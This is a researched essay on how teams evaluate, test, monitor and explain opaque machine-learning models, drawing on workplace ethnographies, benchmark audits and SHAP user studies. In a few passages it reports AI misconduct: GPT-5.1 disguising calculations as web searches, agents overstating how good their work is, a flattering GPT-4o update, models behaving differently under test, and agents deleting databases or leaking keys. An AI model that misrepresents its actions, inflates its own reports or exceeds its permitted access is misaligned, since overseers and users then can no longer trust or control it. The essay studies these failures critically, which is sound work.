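Martin, the director of data science, was "disappointed" in both churn models. Parth, an analyst at DeltaTribe, had expected scores of 80% or 90% and later said his expectations had been "shattered". The scores did not rise, but the data scientists' disappointment faded as they gave less weight to the number.

They argued that churn is extremely hard to predict, since a customer may cancel because a boss said so, and no dataset records that. They also argued that a few correct predictions were better than none. According to Passi and Jackson, the team came to see a score of 30 as 30 more than zero instead of 70 less than 100.

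Both arguments are reasonable, but zero is the wrong baseline. As with Max's 76%, the right comparison is with chance, which here means the overall churn rate. Lift is the ratio of precision to that rate:

lift = precision / share of all customers who leave

A precision of 30% gives a lift of 6 if 5% of customers leave, which makes the model very useful, but a lift of only 1.2 if 25% leave. DeltaTribe would have known its churn rate, so the team could have tested its claim that the models were better than nothing. Passi and Jackson don't report the rate or any such test.

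The models had at first labelled each customer as likely to leave or not, which drew attention to how many labels were wrong. The team also changed this, ranking customers by their estimated probability of leaving instead. Martin said this would "deemphasize the 30%" and direct the business team to the customers at greatest risk.

Good reasons support using a ranked list, whatever the motive. A yes-or-no label hides the difference between a customer with a 51% chance of leaving and one with a 95% chance, and a company that can make only 100 calls needs to know whom to call first. A web article on medical prediction, *In Machine Learning Predictions for Health Care the Confusion Matrix*, finds "an essential misdirection for prediction" in sensitivity and specificity. Both metrics start with people whose outcome is known, but someone using a prediction has to act before the outcome.

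But the team would also have to test a ranked list, by checking that customers near the top leave more often than those further down. If it wants to treat the estimates as probabilities, it must also check that about 80% of customers with an estimate of 0.8 leave. Without these tests, the ranking could be as unreliable as the labels, and its mistakes would be harder to notice.

### The feature-importance meeting

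On 9 June 2017 the data science team presented the results to Parth and Charles, another DeltaTribe analyst. They showed a list of feature importances, which are weights that indicate how much a model relied on each input. The inputs near the top included whether a customer had enabled email and voice services and how much the customer used the platform. Martin asked whether the list matched the analysts' "gut feeling". "Definitely!" Charles replied. "These are things we already focus on."

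Within minutes, both analysts called the results useful because the list of inputs had persuaded them. During the hour-long meeting, someone mentioned performance metrics once, and nobody inspected any customer accounts.

Such a list can expose a gross mistake. Analysts would probably have objected to a model that relied heavily on customers' ID numbers. But a model can use sensible inputs and still predict badly. The better model had a precision of 30%, so seven out of ten customers it flagged would not leave.

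It is also unclear what list of top inputs would have counted against the models. Parth asked why an input that DeltaTribe considered important was missing from the top ten. Daniel suggested that the company might already be acting on it, which would make it less useful for predicting who would leave. This can happen if, for example, staff win back every customer who stops logging in, because not logging in then no longer predicts cancellation. But Charles had just said that the company already focused on the inputs at the top, and by Daniel's reasoning those should have become less important too. Together, the two responses let the team count familiar inputs as a sign that the model worked and excuse a missing one. In a different DeepNetwork project, business staff rejected a model whose results completely matched what they already knew, because it gave them "no new information".

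Parth and Charles agreed to a pilot to see whether the results would help lower the churn rate. The pilot was sensible even though their reason for trusting the models was weak. A false alarm would waste some of DeltaTribe's staff time and lead to a needless call to a customer. A hospital or a bank would need stronger evidence before exposing people to a model.

### Trusted scores that misled

Passi and Jackson noticed that staff at DeepNetwork broke disappointing numbers down into their parts but often took high ones at face value. A high score can need just as much scrutiny, as AI developers learned from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that compares models on 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A model reads the description of a fault, changes the code, and passes if the new code satisfies tests that the model cannot see. When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, three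 software engineers independently reviewed each problem. It became a standard measure of progress in coding. OpenAI also tracks that progress under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models.

OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It had audited 138 problems that one of its models, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In most of these, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

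OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the task description, for some problems, so the models must have seen this material in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it referred to an option from a later release of the software. The hidden tests required this option, although the task description did not.

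Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points on a 500-problem benchmark. The best score by any model had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. The possible distortion was therefore as large as the recent progress, although OpenAI does not attribute all 31 solutions to prior exposure and the two figures do not measure the same thing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

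OpenAI began to question the benchmark after progress on it slowed, and the audit covered only problems that a model had struggled with. Those problems were the right place to look for tests that reject correct solutions, but checking only them could easily miss tests that accept wrong ones.

A score can also mislead when the test is sound but covers too little. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) studied this with AI agents, which are models that plan, carry out and test long pieces of work on their own. They gave 14 models 26 difficult engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database, and had each model attempt every task eight times. Most tasks came with cases the agents could use to check their work. The researchers then graded the final result on hidden cases, on a scale from 0 (the starting solution) to 100 (the estimated best achievable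 result).

On the 21 tasks where Cole and colleagues could compare scores on provided and hidden cases, the models' work scored 18 points lower on the hidden ones. When the researchers asked the models to forecast their hidden scores from their run logs, the forecasts were 21 points too high on average. The ranges meant to contain the true score 80% of the time did so in only 55% of runs. On two tasks that tested the work on new machines or new regions, the models forecast scores of 75 to 82 but achieved 24 to 33.

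In half of the runs, the agents noted that their work might not carry over to other cases, but the forecasts for these runs were as inflated as for the rest. On two tasks, the researchers gave finished runs another hour and told some of the agents to test each change on the provided cases. Those agents more often submitted their work unchanged, but they scored no better than agents given a neutral instruction. When the extra hour made the work worse, the score on the provided cases stayed level or rose almost nine times out of ten, because the agents were repeating a check that did not cover the failures.

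The provided cases were still useful for comparing versions. Picking the attempt that scored best on them raised the hidden score by 6.4 points compared with picking at random, about half the gain from a perfect choice. But a team deciding whether to release a new model may badly misjudge how well it will work, even if the team is right that it is better than the old one. Max's 76% could have led to the same mistake, because he had deleted the borderline applicants before testing.

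Cole and colleagues kept only tasks that were hard for leading agents, so the gap may be different in ordinary engineering. Their forecasts also came from AI models, and human practitioners might judge their own work better or worse. But if a company lets an agent build a system and relies on the agent's report that the system is ready, the company's evidence will reflect the agent's overconfidence.

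### Adaptation or rationalisation?

A team that changes its threshold after seeing a result may have learned something. At the start of the churn project, nobody knew how predictable cancellations were, and Parth's hope for 80% or 90% had no stated basis. The BBC's thresholds were provisional from the beginning. Keeping an arbitrary threshold would not have made either team more rigorous. Similarly, OpenAI was right to abandon SWE-bench Verified once it knew about the benchmark's flaws, even though scores were still rising.

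Alternatively, people may want to release a model and look for a standard it already meets. This can produce false successes even when everyone is honest. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one, and each metric has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. If a team checks ten independent metrics, the chance that at least one shows an improvement is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. If the team then decides that metric was the important one, it will release a model that is no better.

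In the churn project, the data scientists changed the presentation after the low scores arrived, and Martin openly said he wanted to play the number down. That looks like rationalisation, as does the habit of examining bad numbers more closely than good ones. But a ranked list suited the company's problem, and the team was willing to test it in a pilot. The team reached a defensible decision with arguments it had not checked. The BBC case is harder to judge, because a readjusted threshold could reflect either a considered view of public service or a wish to release a system.

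Records of when and why a threshold changed would help separate the two readings. A reason the team recorded before the test is more convincing than one it gave after a poor result. A team that only ever lowers its threshold is probably rationalising, since a team that is learning should sometimes raise it or reject a model that passed. A team that changes its threshold should also test the model against the new one on fresh data, because the old data influenced the choice.

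For DeltaTribe, the best evidence would have come from a pilot in which staff contacted a randomly chosen half of the customers on the list and left the other half alone as a control group. The cancellation rate in the control group would show whether the predictions were right, and the difference between the halves would show whether contacting people helped. Daniel told the analysts that if they focused on the customers at risk and those customers didn't cancel, "This is good." Without a control group, though, that result could mean either that contacting the customers worked or that the model had flagged people who never meant to leave.

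## What testing and monitoring can show about an opaque model

A pilot like DeltaTribe's tries a model on real customers, but it can reveal only failures that happen during the pilot and somebody notices. Teams that regularly release new versions depend on this kind of evidence. They test each version, give it to a few users, watch it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. How well this protects people depends on how often the model fails, how many people use it and whether anyone can see the failures.

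### Production as the real test

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers in 2021 and 2022 for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*. All had been responsible for a model in production, meaning in everyday use, and they worked in areas including self-driving cars, banking and chatbots. The title echoes a remark by an engineer at a large cloud-computing company.

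The engineers trusted quick experiments more than theories about why a change should work. A manager in autonomous vehicles said people have principled positions and intuitions, but the most important thing was "scary high experimentation velocity". Many kept the same model and gave it new inputs, which they thought brought the biggest gains. Nobody reported a scientific method for deciding how often to retrain a model, and one engineer at a financial technology company described its retraining schedule as "finger to the wind".

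Ten of the 18 engineers said that a change that did well in experiments often went through a staged release, in which a company gives a new version to a small share of users and widens access if nothing goes wrong. The engineers reviewed the results themselves before each step, but often judged them by business metrics. At a website-building software company, a change could go to everyone if it brought a statistically significant rise in subscriptions. That test would not stop a harmful model that people like, such as OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update.

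Ten engineers also described adding failures from live use to their test data. At a small language-technology company, three people reviewed a queue of failed predictions every week, and analysts then collected similar examples. Testing on past failures helps a team notice if one returns, but a failure enters the queue only after somebody has spotted it.

After release, engineers took turns being on call, usually for a week or two, and received automatic alerts when data or predictions looked wrong. There were far too many alerts. An engineer who worked on recommender systems ignored most of them and estimated that 90% needed no immediate action. At an advertising company, new staff "freak out" during their first two turns, so they begin by shadowing a colleague. Ignoring alerts is reasonable when nearly all are false, but it makes a real failure easier to miss.

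When a model failed, engineers usually got the service working again before finding the cause. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022), an earlier account of the same interviews, six engineers describe switching to a simpler, older or retrained model. Others added rules by hand. One team's customer-service chatbot could invent a business's opening hours. The engineers prevented this, without needing to know why it happened, by blocking every suggested reply that mentioned a time.

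Shankar and colleagues collected engineers' own accounts before the release of ChatGPT. They did not ask about risk or fairness, so their study is weak evidence about which safety checks the teams skipped. It does show how the engineers tried things, observed the results and fixed problems in place of understanding the model.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A cautious team wants to know how large *p* could be if all the tests were clean. It can find the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

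(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* tests without a failure, a team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. They credit the formula to the statistician Hanley and advise using it for more than 30 cases.

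A model that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still fail once in 1,000 uses. Its real failure rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. To bring that upper limit down to one failure per million uses, the team would need three million tests without a failure.

The tests must also be new to the model. If a team finds a failure, fixes it and reruns the same 3,000 cases, a clean result is weak evidence about other cases, because the fix was designed to pass these. Fresh cases solve that problem, but a developer who restarts the count after every failure and keeps testing until there is a long clean run will eventually get one by luck, even if none of the fixes work.

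Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a way to keep checking without this error. They estimate the chance that the next use will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. Ecologists face the same problem when they ask how likely the next animal is to belong to a new species. The Good–Turing estimate, a classic answer, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 14 kinds of failure each occurred exactly once in 2,000 test sessions, the estimate is 14/2,000, or 0.7%.

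Li and colleagues turn this into an upper limit on the rate of new kinds of failure, which stays valid however often the developer checks it. Their method bets against the claim that new kinds of failure still occur at some rate *u*. The winnings grow a little with every session that brings no new kind of failure and shrink when one appears. If the claim is true, the bet can't be expected to make a profit, so large winnings are evidence that the rate is below *u*. The developer can stop testing when the limit falls below a level chosen in advance.

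A team can also learn more from each test than whether the model passed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely a language model was to give a dangerous answer to each question, even if it usually refused. They found that the highest of these probabilities rose in a regular way as they tried more questions. If *p* is the probability for one question and *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), then near the top of the range the share *S* of questions that score above *ψ* roughly follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

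log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether a known danger needs more work, but ten scores are a small basis for a forecast. The method also requires someone to name the dangerous behaviour first, so it can't reveal a failure nobody has thought of.

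### What a staged release can catch

A staged release adds real users to the test. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 uses and the first stage lasts for 10,000 uses. The chance of at least one failure during that stage is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 9.5%

More than nine times out of ten, the team will see no failures in the first stage and widen access. This calculation assumes that the team hears about every failure. If users report only 1% of failures, the chance of receiving any report falls to about 0.1%.

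| Uses so far | Expected failures | Chance that a failure has occurred | Chance of a report if users report 1% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.99% | 9.5% |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | almost 100% | 63% |

After ten million uses, the model will have failed about 100 times, and there is still a 37% chance that the company has not heard about any of the failures.

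Unreported failures also weaken the rule of three. If users report a share *r* of failures, then *n* uses without a report show only that the failure rate is below about 3/(*n* × *r*). For 10,000 uses and a reporting rate of 1%, that limit is 3%, so the first stage could have contained 300 failures with none reported. If the company instead checked a random sample of 1,000 outputs itself and found no failures, the limit would be 0.3%, provided its staff can recognise a failure.

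Replaying old conversations gives a team many realistic tests without exposing users to the new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company removes an older model's reply from a past conversation, has the new model write another, and searches the new replies for undesired behaviour. The research paper on the method, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), explains that most safety tests give little evidence about how often a failure will occur in use.

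OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations and predicted how often 20 kinds of undesired behaviour would occur. Half of its predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate it later observed, though the worst were off by a factor of about ten. This is much better evidence than a pilot that finds no problems, because OpenAI compared its predictions with what happened after release. It had also recorded its predictions about GPT‑5.4 in advance.

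Rare failures are still hard to detect. OpenAI does not expect to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 9.5% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. According to Jones and colleagues, language models in use answer billions of queries a day. At a rate of one in ten million, every billion would contain about 100 failures.

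### When the arithmetic stops working

These calculations assume that the test cases resemble real use. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* discusses a neural network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Its developers reported that it outperformed dermatologists, but they had trained it mostly on images of white skin, and it is unreliable on other skin tones. Thousands of clean tests on white patients would not reveal this weakness. Even a mixed test set may contain too few of the relevant cases. If 60 of 3,000 clean tests involve dark skin, the limit for those patients is 3/60, or 5%, 50 times the limit for the whole set.

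The way people use a model can change after it is tested. OpenAI warns that past conversations may not match what people will ask of a more capable model or after a major world event. A language model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Someone must also be able to see the failures. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that someone had swapped two variables in a change to a training program. Training accuracy was high, and the engineer believed no test would have found the mistake. A colleague noticed it while reading the code. Another engineer, who worked in finance, had to wait at least two weeks to learn how well a model had done, and sometimes never found out. A model can do considerable damage in that time even if every alert is working.

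OpenAI found a less obvious example in GPT‑5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. A user who got the right answer had no reason to complain. OpenAI says its simulation would have exposed this "calculator hacking" before release. The company could look for it by reading the model's actions and written reasoning, which users' ratings do not capture. OpenAI warns that the method may miss such behaviour if future models' reasoning is harder to read.

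Finally, learning from a model's failures in use is acceptable only if someone can undo the harm. Carillon's *Closing the Algorithmic Black Box* describes a case at RTBF, Belgium's French-language public broadcaster. After RTBF published articles about a journalist who had died by suicide at its headquarters, its news recommender paired them only with articles about workplace abuse and employees' well-being, which seemed to imply that the broadcaster was to blame. Staff switched the system off the next day, but that could not undo the effect on anyone who had already seen the suggestions.

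A smaller first stage would have reduced the number of people affected, but it offers less protection when one failure can cause a disaster. Li and colleagues mention AI agents that delete important databases or leak the keys that give access to a company's systems. For failures like these, a team needs safeguards that work the first time, such as backups or limits on what the agent may do.

### Can evidence replace understanding?

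Martin treated good results as a substitute for an explanation, combining "implicit trust" with "explicit verification." Some philosophers also think people can learn from opaque models, but they ask for more than good results.

Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world through a model is what she calls link uncertainty, rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is about. Her first example is a model by the economist Thomas Schelling. He placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin when fewer than 30% of its neighbours were its own kind. The board ended up segregated. The model is completely transparent, but it could not explain segregation in real cities until researchers had evidence about how people choose where to live.

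Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. The melanoma detector has a strong link to its subject, because doctors already know that a mole's appearance can indicate cancer. The link is weaker for Deep Patient, which predicts 78 medical conditions from hospital records. It had unexpected trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspected the cause was widespread screening at routine check-ups. This suggests to Sullivan that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. The third network guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight man 91% of the time, but it relied partly on grooming and how people pose for such pictures. Its score therefore does not support the researchers' theory about the biological origins of sexual orientation.

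This argument is about scientific understanding rather than product safety, but part of it carries over. A team needs some reason, apart from the score, to believe that a model's inputs are connected to the outcome in a way that will last. A high score can't provide this reason, as the photograph example shows. Sullivan also thinks developers need a rough idea of what a model responds to, so that they can reject a wolf detector that is really detecting snow.

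A second argument is that people don't need to explain an opaque output if they can check independently whether it is right. Mathematicians trained a neural network to predict one property of knots from several others. It was right about 78% of the time, which suggested that the properties were connected. They guessed at the connection, found counterexamples, corrected their guess and proved a theorem. The proof is valid no matter how the network worked. Similarly, a network that predicted aftershock locations led geophysicists to three physical quantities that their theory had neglected, and they could then test the improved theory without relying on the network.

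On this view, opacity becomes a problem when people treat a model's output as the finding or use it to make a high-stakes decision. Most of the models in these workplace studies are used this way. A lender acts on a score, and a hospital acts on a warning, before anyone knows whether the output was right. The argument fits AI-written code better, since developers can review and test the code before they use it.

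Rare and hidden failures can escape both safeguards. Even with good evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer, a detector may misread one image in 100,000 for reasons unrelated to medicine. Independent checking finds errors only in the outputs that somebody checks, and checking GPT‑5.1's arithmetic would not have revealed that it misrepresented what it was doing. In principle, someone who understood a model's internal computations could find such a fault before it caused a failure. It is encouraging that a person found the swapped variables by reading the code, but people had written that code, and nobody can read a trained network's parameters in the same way.

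### Repairs that close off questions

RTBF dealt with failures in its news recommender one at a time. Carillon worked there one or two days a week from May 2022 to June 2023, as an assistant to the director of data management. The system broke down four times during its development and introduction. Staff fixed each of the two technical faults within days, but the other two faults, which concerned what the system recommended, took months to repair.

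A few weeks after the first version went live, editors complained that the algorithm was "broken". It was recommending old weather forecasts and sports results, and still promoting the launch of the government's COVID-19 app long after the pandemic had subsided. In response, RTBF set up a committee of editorial and technical managers. Staff labelled a sample of articles by how long they would stay relevant, from 24 hours to indefinitely, and used the labels to train a second algorithm that filtered out stale news. The project was supposed to involve the editorial teams, but the technical teams did most of the labelling.

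After the articles about the journalist's death, RTBF added rules against recommendations on sensitive topics, conditions that each article had to meet, and a way for editors to mark an article as unsuitable. This time the editorial teams helped write the rules.

Carillon calls these repairs "patching" because each one corrected a visible fault and left the basic design alone. The committee discussed how to improve the recommendations but not whether an algorithm should help decide which news people see. Editors who had stayed uninvolved began to suggest refinements, such as promoting longer articles and local news. By the end of the fieldwork, staff hardly mentioned the system in meetings and used its results without asking how it had produced them. In Carillon's view, the repairs had helped make the recommender a black box that people took for granted.

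A simpler explanation for the silence is that the system had improved and people had less to complain about. Carillon does not report how often the system made bad recommendations before and after the repairs, so it is hard to tell how much of the new trust was deserved. Most of the evidence also comes from the project's supporters at a single organisation. But Carillon does report that project managers worried breakdowns would give their opponents arguments, and that they talked repeatedly about winning back sceptics. They had spent a lot on the system and wanted to keep it. This looks more like an effect of incentives than of a belief that nobody needs to understand an algorithm.

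Patches also accumulate in ordinary companies, where they can make the whole system harder to understand. Shankar and colleagues found that most of the systems their participants described had grown into "pipeline jungles" of models, rules and filters. One engineer said it was too risky to remove old filters even after the model had improved, because nobody could predict what else would break.

Patching a model with an output filter can be safer than retraining it. If the filter only blocks bad outputs, the system's earlier record of clean uses remains relevant. A retrained model may fail in new ways, so the team has to start counting clean uses again. Either way, fixing one failure provides little evidence about failures nobody has seen.

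At RTBF, an editor identified one problem without waiting for monitoring to detect it. During the discussions after the journalist's death, the editor pointed out that someone who read about the political party MR might be shown more and more articles about it. During an election this could look like bias, and RTBF has a duty to be neutral. The project managers thought that both serious breakdowns might have been avoided if the editorial teams had been involved from the start.

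## How data scientists use and misread explanation tools

Explanation tools, which score how much each input contributed to a model's output, may help engineers find faults that testing misses. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced one of the most widely used, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP starts from a baseline, the model's average output without any information about the case. It then adds the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. The size of each change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from a joint effort among the players.

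Suppose a model has two inputs, A and B. Its baseline is 10. Its output is 30 given only A, 20 given only B, and 50 given both.

| Order | Change from A | Change from B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 50 − 30 = 20 |
| B first, then A | 50 − 20 = 30 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 25 | 15 |

The contributions of 25 and 15 add up to 40, which is the distance from the baseline to the final output. For an input *i* in a full set of inputs *F*, the general formula is

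φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S ⊆ F∖{i}</sub> [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here *S* is a group of inputs the model already has, and *f*(*S*) is its output given only those inputs. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, each fraction is 1/2.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only the Shapley value formula splits a model's output into a sum of input contributions while meeting three conditions. The contributions must account for the whole output, an absent input must get zero, and an input's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input matters more.

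Software usually has to approximate the formula. The number of groups doubles with each extra input, so a loan dataset with 20 columns has more than a million. Most models also can't run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other cases and averages the results. A common shortcut is to treat the inputs as unrelated. The software may then run the model on a 22-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and the scores will partly reflect the model's predictions for impossible cases like this.

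### What the scores leave out

A SHAP score describes the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. If the right answer in the example were 20, the contributions would still be 25 and 15. The score also doesn't show what causes what in the world. If a model has learned that married people tend to earn more, marriage will get a positive score, but that isn't evidence that getting married would raise anyone's pay.

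A SHAP score may not show how much the model's output would change if an input were absent. For example, if input A alone adds 20 to the output and input B alone adds 10, but together they add 40, the output rises from 10 to 50. SHAP splits the extra 10 equally, so A scores 25 and B scores 15. Yet without A, the output would fall by 30, from 50 to 20. The two scores also don't show that A and B reinforce each other.

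SHAP can show quite accurately that a model relies on a mistake, but a person still has to recognise it as a mistake. Lundberg and Lee presented better agreement with human intuition as one of SHAP's advantages. That is a sensible goal for making explanations readable, but a faulty model may work in a way that no sensible person would, and an accurate explanation of it should look strange.

### Who uses explanations at work

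For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools. Most of them struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain inputs and hoped the tools would help. The other thirty or so described how their organisations used explanations. The most common explanations were scores for each input feature, and most of these were Shapley values.

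Engineers and data scientists used these explanations most, usually as a "sanity check" before release. Experts such as loan officers came next, and the people affected by a model's decisions rarely saw an explanation. One research scientist said senior managers strongly promoted explainability, though it sometimes became a formality.

One organisation in the study helped lenders explain their credit models. Before a launch, the lenders' risk analysts looked at Shapley values to make sure that the model used the same inputs a person would. The organisation had also tried LIME, a tool that fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs around a single case, and found that its explanations did not match human intuition. The explanations may have been poor, since other researchers had found that LIME's results vary with the random samples it draws. But an accurate explanation of a bad model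 can also conflict with intuition, so people can't tell from the mismatch alone whether the explanation or the model is at fault.

Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) describe a similar pattern in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, based on interviews with 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. Technical staff often used SHAP and LIME to understand their models, but the companies had no standard way to explain a model to its users. Ten participants found it hard to communicate with non-technical people, and seven complained that, without a standard approach, they had to decide case by case.

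Nine also worried about security and privacy. One data scientist pointed out that if a car insurer explained exactly why it suspected fraud, fraudsters could use the explanation to avoid detection. This is a good reason to limit what outsiders see, but it does not apply to checks within the company.

Both studies rely on what people said about their work. They show that the sanity check is common but do not show how often it finds a fault. To measure that, researchers need to know what is wrong with a model before they watch someone inspect it.

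### Planted faults that data scientists missed

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how data scientists use explanation tools. They first asked six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work, then built six such problems into a realistic task and watched 11 people work through it with an explanation tool. The paper became a starting point for later studies of how practitioners use these tools.

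The task used 1994 US census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Five participants used SHAP. The other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each input, so a person can look at each curve on its own.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Changed age to 38, the average, for 10% of people with high incomes | 4 of 11 |
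| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Included education twice, in two formats | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Sorted weekly working hours into four broad bands | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether the 1994 model would work well now | 10 of 11 |
| Too little evidence | Asked how to improve the model, based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

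On average, each participant noticed about 2.5 of the six problems. This overstates what they found unaided, because the questions about old data and the 20 predictions nearly revealed two of the problems. The other four were hidden in the data, and participants noticed one in 11 of 44 chances (11 people times four problems), or a quarter. Kaur and colleagues counted a problem as noticed if a participant showed any confusion or suspicion, or asked for more testing. Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

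The researchers had altered the data by giving the age of 38 only to people with high incomes, so the model learned to treat being 38 as a sign of a high income. The charts correctly showed a spike at that age. One participant saw it and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a separate statistical test, which also linked age with income, and concluded, "All's good!" But the test used the same altered data as the model, so it was bound to reproduce the error.

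Some participants trusted the tools because other people did. One who had not fully understood SHAP values reasoned that the tool was popular and must be showing the values for a reason. But two others made little use of the tools, which they felt did not explain enough.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, using the same data and models. About half saw genuine charts. The rest saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared most important.

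The false charts made respondents less confident that the model was reasonable, so they did not completely ignore what the charts showed. But the false charts did not significantly change how ready respondents thought the model was for release, or how many voiced a suspicion about the data, the model or the tool. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model as more ready than not. One respondent who looked at a false chart said it made "actual sense" that the model predicted a high income for a married, college-educated man or woman in full-time work.

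At most 5.6% of respondents could accurately say what the scores on any type of chart represented, and about half did not understand them at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true answers.

Experience helped a little. People who had worked with machine learning for longer tended to read the charts more accurately and were less willing to release the model. They were also less confident that the explanations and the model were reasonable. Kaur and colleagues describe both links between experience and confidence as strong, but the correlations are only −0.17 and −0.27, so experience accounts for about 3% and 7% of the variation in confidence. One respondent with two months' experience worried about the spike in age, while another with four years' experience looked at false charts and saw no red flags, "as confirmed by the explanations".

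People who used the GAM read its charts more accurately and with less mental effort than SHAP users read theirs. Bell and colleagues found no such advantage for interpretable models among people who worked in education and real estate. Training or the design of the charts may explain why the findings differ.

The setting was artificial, and many of the participants came from one large company. They had no colleagues to consult and no real borrowers or employees to worry about, so they may have been less careful than usual. On the other hand, the researchers asked directly about each input they had tampered with, a hint that data scientists don't get at work.

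### Do experts do better?

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, compared 12 data scientists they classed as experts with 11 they classed as novices. Participants could write their own code and use SHAP charts to explore a model that predicted which Titanic passengers survived. Each then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the data, the model and the explanations.

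Experts began with the purpose of the data and formed hypotheses, then used SHAP to check some of them. They typically studied one chart of each kind and skimmed the rest. Novices started from the charts. They read each one closely, built stories around it and went back to it before answering.

Novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and experts 74.2%. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the gap more to these styles than to ability. Novices remembered the charts better because they had inspected all of them, and they also spent a larger share of the session on the SHAP tutorial (12.1%, against 8.7% for experts). Many of the questions tested this knowledge, such as which inputs were most important or what the colours on a chart meant. A person could do well on such questions and still not notice that the data were wrong.

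The gap could easily be due to chance. It is less than one question out of ten, and scores varied a lot within each group, with standard deviations of 16.4 points for novices and 17.3 for experts. The standard error of the difference is

√(16.4²/11 + 17.3²/12) ≈ 7.0 points

The observed difference of 6.7 points is smaller than that. If experts and novices were equally good at the test, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in three.

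The "expert" and "novice" labels are also imprecise. All 23 participants were between 21 and 30 years old, and half of the experts had less than a year and a half of job experience. Naqvi and colleagues sorted people using a test of AI literacy, but overruled the result when an interview suggested otherwise. Seven of the 11 novices had scored above the cut-off for experts, and one expert had scored below it. The researchers had reason to be wary of test scores, because they had discarded an earlier round of recruits after finding that most of the high scorers knew much less than their results implied and were using generative AI during the sessions.

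The study is better evidence of how people reason with SHAP than of who reasons best with it. Novices tended to treat the charts as the truth. One wrongly recalled a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive and decided that a prediction fitted this pattern. Another correctly read the charts as showing that women were more likely to survive.

The Titanic data made this kind of storytelling easy because most people know something about the disaster and can explain why class or age affected a passenger's chances of survival. They would find this harder with an unfamiliar medical dataset, where a mistake could hurt someone.

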